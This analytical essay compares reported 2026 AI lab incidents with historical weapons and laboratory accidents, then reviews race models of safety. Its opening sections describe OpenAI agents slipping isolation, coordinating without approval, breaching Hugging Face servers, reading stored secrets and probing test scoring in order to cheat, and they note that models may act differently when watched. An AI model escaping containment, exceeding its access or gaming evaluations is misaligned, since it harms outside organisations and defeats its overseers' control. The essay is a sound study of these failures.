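METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn from its review without the public finding out, and could remove its own private information from the report. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it thought were weakly supported or not very relevant, partly because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. Even so, OpenAI had received a fairly specific warning before the summer.

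That spring OpenAI was training a research model it did not intend to release. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating with others in a way nobody had approved, and agents using the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it, but nobody stopped the work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security problem in July did not understand the importance of what the team had seen.

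On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on call decided the test in progress did not need to stop. Their reasoning is not public, but the test measured hacking ability, so they may have thought some suspicious activity was normal.

On 4 July the agents caused so much traffic that an internal service failed. The security team opened an investigation the next day, removed the access the agents had gained and had the service rebuilt by 8 July. OpenAI then resumed the tests without yet understanding that its models were repeatedly getting around their restrictions.

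The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into other companies' systems. The most serious intrusion, between 11 and 13 July, was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### Finding the culprit

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July, OpenAI's security team traced an alert about unusual activity to OpenAI's own agents. The team linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

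On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page review. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

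The reviewers also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents had done this. In July OpenAI thought the agents had been looking for the answers to their hacking test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored, in case the scoring system rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

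Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had also let the agents use far more computing power for reasoning than its customers can buy. Some agents refused to join the attack once they saw what the others were doing. That is mildly encouraging, but a company cannot rely on such refusals when hundreds of other agents carry on.

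For the independent review, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not assess the decisions made in May and June or how OpenAI restarted the tests. The public knows about those decisions mainly from OpenAI. The company did volunteer several embarrassing facts, and it gave the reviewers about 1,300 records of what agents had done and reasoned. Still, the reviewers could say much more about the agents' behaviour than about the behaviour of the people supervising them.

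### How OpenAI judged its own control

OpenAI misjudged the risk. Its staff had tested the barriers around the models and believed the barriers worked. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) still described the setting for such tests as a "highly isolated environment", though some employees had known since late May that agents were getting onto the internet from environments meant to prevent it.

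OpenAI had also removed the safeguards that stop customers from hacking with its models, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. This made sense as a test of ability, since a model that refuses to hack would score badly however skilled it was. But it meant that models unusually good at hacking had fewer restraints than OpenAI's ordinary products, and that OpenAI was relying heavily on isolation.

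OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on monitoring its main training runs and the agents its staff used, because it considered those the most dangerous. Its systems for reading the models' written reasoning did not run on the July hacking tests. OpenAI had recognised that its models might misbehave, but was wrong about where they were most likely to do so.

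OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team to the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is easier to design a good monitor after studying the behaviour it needs to catch. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the on-call staff had already let a test continue after the alert on 27 June.

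OpenAI's change to its procedures therefore matters at least as much as its new software. In June the staff seem to have needed a reason to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

It is hard to tell how much competition contributed. OpenAI wrote in July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and it estimated in August that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A company under less pressure might have adopted such measures sooner. But there is no published account of employees continuing a test because they feared falling behind Anthropic or China. The training may also have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a goal by forbidden means, a mistake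 that a laboratory with no competitors could also make.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also gained access to outside systems during testing, though containment had failed differently than at OpenAI. Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access, so they did not need to break out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta blamed an outside testing company for a similar mistake with a model Meta was developing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

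These two cases are better evidence about how well the companies controlled their own organisations than about whether models can get past good barriers, because people had left internet access open. Someone at each company should have known whether a model being tested for dangerous abilities was connected to the internet. Meta was still responsible for knowing this after it hired a testing company.

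The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models in the July incident. The counts would also depend on how many tests the institute ran on each model and how hard they were, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's models were more dangerous.

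The incidents became public within weeks, whereas governments hid most of the biological accidents for decades. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its part in it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole matter secret. But it could have waited longer than a day or two to admit responsibility. Its admission may have made it easier for Anthropic and Meta to admit problems of their own. Outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents the companies have noticed but not disclosed.

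### What OpenAI paused

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The two-week pause applied to its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI continued some work under stricter controls, so it paused less than a reader of the framework might have expected. It also said it would revise the framework.

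A week later, Anthropic said it did not need to pause because the safeguards set out in a 186-page report were good enough. Axios noted that this reversed the two companies' usual positions, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. Both positions could be reasonable if Anthropic's safeguards were better than the other company's. But Anthropic had recently disclosed that it had accidentally connected models to the internet, so outsiders had some reason to be sceptical.

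Competition for staff may have made OpenAI more cautious. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that without a pause, even more researchers would have left. Companies in this race need a small number of skilled people who can easily find work elsewhere, and many of those people care about safety. This gives them a power over their employers that Soviet weapons scientists who disliked their work did not have.

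Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause as a possible model for handling later concerns. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thought a temporary pause by one company was not nearly enough.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had indeed reached the "Critical" level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The first customers received Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations and planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a smaller group of testers.

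OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the delay. The company had moved many employees to safety work and had already been improving Astra's training, so the short delay was not necessarily careless. It also weakens the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its work and still released a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But a pause of a few weeks is little evidence that a company could survive one of six months. OpenAI had also decided for itself how dangerous Astra was, what protection it needed and whether that protection was sufficient.

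OpenAI's best evidence for its judgement was a new test based on the July incident. It gave models some of the hardest tasks from the hacking test, along with tempting chances to attack the surrounding systems. GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

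## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the AI companies' incidents alongside the older weapons programmes. The column on judgement shows whether leaders misjudged a risk, knowingly accepted it, or recognised it and acted.

| Case | Competitive pressure | Effect on safety practice | Containment | Leaders' judgement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang, 1942 | Weak; China had no such weapon | None visible | Failed; Japanese troops fell ill | Misjudged | Fair; the numbers are doubtful |
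| Gruinard, 1942–43 | Fear of Germany | Secrecy prevented a search for carcasses | Failed on the nearby mainland | Misjudged | Strong |
| *Carella*, 1952 | Soviet Union, in the background | None visible | Failed; apparently nobody fell ill | Captain misjudged, officials accepted | Strong |
| Porton Down, 1962 | Slight | None visible | One death | Unclear | Weak on the cause |
| Detrick laboratories, 1943–69 | Germany, then the Soviet Union | Helped to pay for protection | Hundreds of infections, three deaths | Accepted | Strong |
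| American city trials, 1949–69 | Soviet Union | Secrecy; no health checks on residents | None intended; harm disputed | Misjudged, at least after 1951 | Fair |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Soviet programme of unknown size | Ended offensive work | Not tested | Recognised | Strong |
| Aralsk, 1971 | American programme, by then ended | Unknown | Probably failed; three deaths | Probably misjudged | Weak; source disputed |
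| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The same | Kept the plant producing | Failed; at least 66 deaths | Probably misjudged | Strong on the source, weak on the cause |
| Vector, 1988 | The same | Long hours and secrecy | One death | Unclear | Weak |
| Windscale, 1957 | Deadline for a hydrogen bomb | Hurried changes, overstretched staff | Partly failed | Managers misjudged, Cockcroft recognised | Strong |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Soviet thermonuclear test | Rushed designs | Failed; fallout on four inhabited atolls | Misjudged, but accepted at Ailuk | Strong |
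| Fear of igniting the air, 1942–46 | Germany | None harmful | Held | Recognised | Strong |
| American nuclear weapons accidents, 1950–80 | Fear of surprise attack | Armed bombers kept in the air | No nuclear explosion; plutonium scattered | Mostly accepted | Fair; luck is hard to exclude |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Other AI companies | Unproven | Failed | Misjudged | Strong on the agents, weaker on the managers |
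| Anthropic and Meta, 2026 | Other AI companies | Unproven | Failed; internet access left open | Probably misjudged | Weak; mostly the companies' accounts |

Leaders misjudged the danger, or probably did, in ten of the sixteen rows. Most of these cases became famous because they went wrong, so that share isn't a reliable estimate of how often leaders misjudge danger in general. Comparing the rows with each other is more useful.

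### Whether competition explains the failures

Nearly every case involves a rival, real or imagined. A race can cause accidents by leading people to do a greater amount of dangerous work, and by making them do it less carefully. If a race doubles the number of laboratories and each is as safe as before, the expected number of accidents doubles. If each laboratory also becomes 50% more dangerous, the expected number triples. Someone who only counts accidents cannot tell how much of the increase came from carelessness.

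The cases support the first effect much better than the second. Britain would probably not have tested anthrax on Gruinard if it had not feared Germany, and the Soviet army might not have been making anthrax in 1979 without belief in an American programme. But Windscale is the only case with a clear record of a deadline leading to particular shortcuts, and even there the inquiry could not settle which kind of cartridge had caught fire. Nobody has shown that fear of a rival hurried the Zhejiang attacks, the captain who released plague near the *Carella* or the shift that started the machines at Sverdlovsk.

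Camp Detrick is evidence against the claim that racing always makes people careless. The American military faced the same enemy in its laboratory work and its outdoor tests, yet it looked for infections among its laboratory staff and not among the residents of San Francisco. Rivalry therefore cannot explain the difference. Unlike the scientists, who knew what they were handling, the residents did not know that they had anything to complain about.

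Iraq's programme had a real deadline. Smithson describes a crash effort in 1990 to produce biological weapons before the expected war over Kuwait. United Nations inspectors later found it hard to believe that Iraqis had done such work in buildings without physical containment. The rush may have made the work more dangerous, but it probably does not explain the lack of containment, because production had begun in 1989. Hussein Kamal, who directed the programme, told Saddam Hussein that workers had come into contact with the agents. If Saddam learned this while the work was going on and let it continue, he was accepting the risk.

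### Secrecy, dictatorship, ignorance and error

Secrecy explains what happened after the accidents better than competition does. Because of it, Fildes did not search the beaches near Gruinard, the *Carella*'s crew did not see a doctor who knew what to look for, and the doctors in Sverdlovsk received a false account of how their patients had caught anthrax. But secrecy is partly a product of competition, since Fildes was afraid of informing Germany. In such cases the race caused harm by encouraging secrecy, so it makes little sense to blame one rather than the other. Officials also keep secrets to avoid embarrassment, and may continue to do so long after the competition has ended.

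Most of the failures in the table were British or American, so dictatorship explains only some of them. Elected governments did not always tell the truth sooner, either. Yeltsin admitted the military cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak after 13 years, while the American public waited 26 years to hear about the San Francisco trial and the British press took 33 to piece together the *Carella*'s story. This comparison makes the Soviet system look slightly better than it was, because Yeltsin spoke only after it had collapsed. Democracies did better when the danger was hard to hide. British officials banned contaminated milk within days of the Windscale fire, whereas Soviet officials warned people about the wrong danger.

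The people involved often did lack relevant scientific knowledge. Nobody knew how long anthrax would last in Gruinard's soil, and Bravo's planners did not know where most of the debris from the previous big test had gone. The physicists who worried about igniting the air were considering an event nobody had observed. Of these three groups, only Bravo's planners treated their ignorance as reassuring.

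Almost every case involves an ordinary mistake, such as a misplaced note, a pricked finger or an internet connection that should have been off. These mistakes explain why an accident happened on a particular day, but not why a single mistake was enough to cause it.

### Accidents where nobody was racing

Laboratories without a military rival had the same failures, which suggests that competition was not the main cause. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox, and she died the next month. Her studio was on the floor above a smallpox laboratory in the medical school. Her mother also fell ill but recovered. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) considered five possible sources but could not establish how the virus had reached Parker. Safety officials prosecuted the university,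 which disputed much of the report, and the magistrates dismissed the case.

Two earlier outbreaks had been warnings. Smallpox from a London laboratory had killed two people in 1973, and an outbreak of 73 cases in 1966 seemed to have started with another photographer in Parker's department. According to the Birmingham Post, Shooter found that several laboratory workers lacked the required training, and that the laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, had told the World Health Organization that the laboratory's work was declining when he had greatly expanded it. The investigators never spoke to Bedson, so his explanation is missing. Outside supervision had not worked well either. A government advisory group on dangerous pathogens had recommended approving the laboratory, and four of Shooter's six investigators belonged to that group.

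SARS, a severe lung disease that spread internationally in 2003, infected laboratory workers in three cities within a year of the epidemic's end. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts six such infections. A student in Singapore was working on a different virus and did not know that SARS had contaminated the samples. In Taipei, a military scientist in a hurry to leave for a conference mishandled a spill. Inspectors there found 12- to 14-hour shifts and no procedure for reporting incidents. In Beijing, a student who did not work with SARS caught it and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Two other students in her department had caught it in February, before she fell ill, but the first official count left them out.

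The same review describes larger accidents. In 1955 American officials licensed a polio vaccine within a day, under political pressure, and batches containing live virus caused 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths. At Pirbright in England in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus reached nearby farms through drains that people at the site already knew were damaged. In 2019 a state-owned vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and more than 10,000 people tested positive for brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock.

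Scientists can also be confident in their own laboratories without having an enemy. After an accident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Dutch influenza researcher Ron Fouchier said in Scientific American's *Bio-Unsafety Level 3*, "I would really doubt that these things would happen in my laboratory." He added that the agency's director would have said the same.

People therefore hurry, ignore known faults and mislead their supervisors even without an arms race. A race could still make this behaviour more common. The control group is also imperfect, because the Taipei laboratory was military and civilian scientists compete with each other for discoveries. Existing lists of incidents need checking too. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of 71 incidents, mislabels the Birmingham medical school as a biodefence site and smallpox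 as a bacterium.

### Why accident rates are hard to compare

Testing whether racing makes laboratories more dangerous would require accident rates from similar laboratories with and without a rival. Calculating those rates requires a reliable count of accidents and a measure of how many people did the work, or for how long, and usually at least one of these is missing.

Counts of laboratory infections are far too low. An anonymous survey in Belgium, described in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, found 74 to 95 infections over about five years in addition to the three already made public. Blacksell and colleagues cite a catalogue of published articles and government reports that contains no laboratory cases of Q fever, a bacterial disease, between 2001 and 2021. Yet the list of 71 incidents includes at least nine people in American laboratories who caught Q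 fever, or whose blood showed signs of infection, between 2006 and 2015. Campaigners and researchers had to request the official records that revealed most of those cases.

The number of workers is missing even more often. In 1940, 15 of the 153 people in one building at the National Institutes of Health developed Q fever pneumonia within 54 days, a rate of about 10 per cent. The larger outbreak there in 1945 and 1946 infected 47 people, but nobody can say whether the risk was higher without knowing how many people used the building. Some of the 47 were only visitors, so even a full staff list would not be enough. The rate also depends on which workers are counted. The 1940 research took place in one second-floor laboratory, and the rate for its staff alone might have been quite different.

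Even published infection rates can be misleading. Detrick's figure of fewer than ten infections per million hours equals up to 2,000 a year for every 100,000 full-time workers. Peng, Bilal and Iqbal (2018), in *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, report British rates of 82.7 per 100,000 in 1988–89 and 16.2 in 1994–95. Detrick's rate could therefore have been about 24 times the earlier British rate. But the later British survey found mainly gut infections, which suggests that many of the staff were testing patients' samples. Detrick's scientists, working decades earlier, handled agents chosen for their ability to cause disease. Peng and colleagues plausibly attribute the British fall to greater awareness and better safety, but a change in the kind of work or in people's willingness to report infections could also have contributed.

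After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States rapidly expanded research on diseases that terrorists might use, which came close to a test of whether rushing makes laboratories less safe. Many more accidents appear in the records from 2003 onwards. According to the compilation of 71 incidents, laboratories may have followed safety standards less closely in the rush, but more research would also produce more accidents at the same accident rate, and campaigners had started requesting records from 2003. Separating these explanations would require the number of hours worked.

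A laboratory that reports 20 small mishaps may well be safer than one that reports none. American laboratories have reported hundreds of possible releases a year since 2008, but only about 1 per cent of recent reports involved an infection.

### The influenza that returned in 1977

The most far-reaching release of the period may have come from vaccine work. In May 1977, a strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier turned up in north-eastern China. The Soviet Union was the first to report it to the World Health Organization, so people called it Russian flu. It infected millions worldwide, mostly people under about 26, because older people had some immunity from the virus's earlier circulation. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) puts its death rate slightly below that of seasonal influenza.

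The virus was almost identical to samples from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so this strain had almost certainly been frozen for most of the intervening years. Some scientists suggested that natural ice had preserved it. In 2006 researchers reported finding a similar virus in meltwater from Siberian lakes, but critics showed two years later that the virus they found had come from a laboratory.

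Rozo and Gronvall compare three ways people could have released the virus. They do not rule out a biological attack, and note that the flu hit people of military age hardest. At the US Air Force Academy, 76 per cent of the cadets fell ill in nine days. But Rozo and Gronvall found little sign that the Soviet programme took influenza seriously as a weapon, and a government that released it would have infected its own conscripts too.

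An escape from a single laboratory is more plausible, but the virus appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time. The World Health Organization ruled out an escape after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. That was weak evidence, since a laboratory responsible for a pandemic would have had strong reason to say the same.

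Rozo and Gronvall favour a vaccine trial that went wrong as the source of the 1977 virus. Both countries had tested live influenza vaccines, which contain weakened virus, and many samples from 1977 had a trait typical of such vaccines. C. M. Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, told a colleague that the virus came from trials in which researchers had deliberately infected several thousand military recruits. This account is second-hand, but Chu was well placed to know. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Koblentz (2024) also considered a vaccine or a trial of this kind the likely source.

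A genetic study published in March 2026 strengthened the case against a natural origin. According to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*, the 1977 virus, unlike the other outbreak viruses in the study, had changed in a way typical of viruses grown in laboratories. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, warned in The New York Times (2026) that such studies still rely on limited samples. The result also does little to show whether the virus came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory escape, because it would have passed through a laboratory in either case.

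Anyone making such a vaccine had reason to be careful. Burke (2024), in *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'*, recounts that in February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine influenza that had infected more than 200 other recruits. The American government prepared to vaccinate the whole country. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* records that in April international experts heard that researchers outside Western Europe were planning live vaccines against the swine virus, and urged extreme caution because such vaccines might spread. Their warning did not cover the old human strain, but the same reasoning applied to it.

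The swine virus never spread beyond the base. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) argues that preparations against it led to the release of the older virus. If this is right, fear of an epidemic had much the same effect as fear of an enemy, and somebody badly misjudged whether the virus could spread. Nobody has identified the people responsible, so it is impossible to say what they knew. Western scientists avoided discussing a laboratory origin because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues, so the rest of the world had little chance to learn from the mistake.

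### What the better records share

The better-run organisations had people with the authority to change how others worked. At Detrick, Wedum's safety division tested procedures that experienced scientists thought safe. Cockcroft had the rank to insist on filters that engineers laughed at. Biopreparat's employees had nobody independent to tell. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers at the Sverdlovsk plant had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. If they complained before the release, as the review implies, the case that the managers misjudged the danger is much stronger.

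Authority to stop work helps only if people use it. The captain off the Isle of Lewis could have waited for the trawler to turn, and OpenAI's on-call staff could have ended the test in June. In both cases the default was to continue. OpenAI has since made stopping the default for severe alerts. Equipment can do this more reliably, for example if a machine cannot start without its filter.

Open reporting mainly limits the harm after something has gone wrong. Doctors gave antibiotics to Geoffrey Bacon's family and colleagues because they knew what had killed him. In Sverdlovsk, where officials blamed meat, medical teams offered many residents vaccination but gave preventive antibiotics only to patients' households. Penalties for silence may also affect whether governments report promptly. Governments have to report serious animal diseases within 24 hours of confirmation, and a country that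 delays risks immediate trade bans. For human diseases, they have 48 hours and face no tangible penalty.

Outside scrutiny depends on what outsiders can find out. The World Health Organization relied on what Bedson told it, and METR examined AI companies that could withdraw from its review without the public knowing. Congress learned much more about the American open-air tests because it could hold hearings and make the Army answer, but the hearings came eight years after the last test.

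These four features often occur together, and usually in richer and more open countries, so the cases cannot show how much each contributes. The features are also easier to notice in an organisation already known to have done well.

### Cases that do not fit

Some groups did well in conditions that should have made them careless. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere got the answer right, even though they worked in secret and believed they were racing Hitler. Nixon gave up biological weapons when his advisers knew almost nothing about the Soviet programme, though having nuclear weapons made that decision much easier.

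Nuclear weapons are the largest exception. They were the subject of the most intense arms race in history, and bombers crashed while carrying them, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Luck contributed, but designers also had an unusually strong reason to prevent one. It would have been impossible to pass off as something else, whereas a small anthrax leak can be mistaken for a disease spread by farm animals.

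OpenAI is an exception in the other direction. It lost control of its models even though METR had warned it about rogue agents and its employees could easily find other jobs. It also admitted responsibility within days of tracing the attack. As far as anyone has reported, no rule barred the staff who had noticed trouble in May from telling the people who let the tests continue in June.

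## Why competition might make people misjudge their control

Leaders in the historical cases often misjudged a danger while they were competing, but there is rarely evidence that the competition caused the mistake. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have suggested several ways it could. The best-known model of a technology race instead explains why people who fully understand a danger might still run the risk.

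### A race between teams that know the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

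A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety raises its chance of causing a disaster by 0.01. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

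The paper's formulas for this case and for two others, in which teams know more, hold up when worked through again. They give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

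More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and neither does a smaller role for skill. Adding teams can make it safer, but only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

More surprisingly, information increases the danger, because teams that do not know how close the race is have less reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the risk is 20 per cent.

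All the teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, so it explains why teams accept risk, not why they misjudge it. Better information about the danger would not change their choices. To lower the risk, a government would have to reduce the enmity between teams, merge some of them or make cutting corners less rewarding.

The model caps enmity at 1, but some people's may be higher. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials in an AI race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. The same passage includes the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implies an enmity above 1. Arthur Compton, who said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk igniting the atmosphere, had an enmity below 1 even during a world war.

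### Adding luck and time

In the original model the highest score always wins, which leaves out the luck in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a number, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and more than 99 per cent if m is 50.

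Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Luck also changes the effect of open information. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but sacrifice more safety if they learn that they are close. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

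They also consider races in which even the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running risky tests along the way. Each side then gets less benefit from its own precautions, since the other side's carelessness may undo them. With full enmity, and each side's safety counting equally, both may take only half as many precautions as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

Their historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. They date the Sverdlovsk outbreak to 1982, but it happened in 1979. They also treat the Trinity test as a case where safety was given less priority while Teller still feared that the air might ignite. But the physicists had checked that danger and judged it correctly.

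Their account of the missile race is more useful because it involves a false belief. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The United States believed that it was behind, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles. Overestimating its rival made a dangerous build-up seem necessary, but the United States could still have judged the dangers of its own missiles correctly. Albert Einstein regretted a similar error. He said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

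In both models the competitors choose their safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that teams in such a static race cannot observe each other and coordinate over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a common disaster, which becomes more likely as the gap grows.

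When the danger is low, the only equilibrium (an outcome that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone) is for both firms to race. At a middling level of danger, they may either race or hold back, and when it is high enough, they hold back. A misjudgement can therefore be disastrous, because two firms that face a high risk but believe it is low will race, while even selfish firms with accurate estimates would have slowed down. Unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, these firms might need only better information about the danger to hold back.

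Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. Firms trying to hold back together need to notice quickly if one of them speeds up. Armstrong's team found that information was harmful, but the teams in their model had no agreement to keep.

### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 online participants played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

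Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people who disliked gambling would choose Unsafe less often. Neither prediction came true. Looking for other patterns, they found that players tended to copy their opponents. If the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this result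 was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the evidence.

Players could see the accumulated risk on their screens, so this experiment also mainly tested how much risk they would accept. Many may have paid little attention to the number, since those facing 60 and 90 per cent behaved so similarly, but the researchers did not report asking players what they believed. Every player had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether people are more reckless in a race than on their own. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas most of the people harmed by Castle Bravo or the Sverdlovsk leak had taken no part in the decisions.

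### How the most optimistic team goes first

The team that goes first in a race may underestimate the risk even if no team is biased. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 10 per cent and five teams estimate it independently. Their estimates are normally distributed around the true figure with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 6 and 14 per cent. The lowest of the five will average about 5.3 per cent. The team with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go first, and it will typically think the risk is about half as large as it is.

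If each team goes ahead when it estimates the risk at below 5 per cent, a single team will wrongly go ahead about 11 per cent of the time. With five teams, the chance that at least one does so is 43 per cent. The chance rises because more teams could underestimate the risk, even though each is as competent as before.

Haste makes the problem worse. If the teams have time for only half as many tests, the standard deviation rises from 4 points to about 5.7, and the lowest estimate falls to about 3.4 per cent on average. Secrecy prevents the teams from reducing the error by comparing results. The average of the five original estimates would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points.

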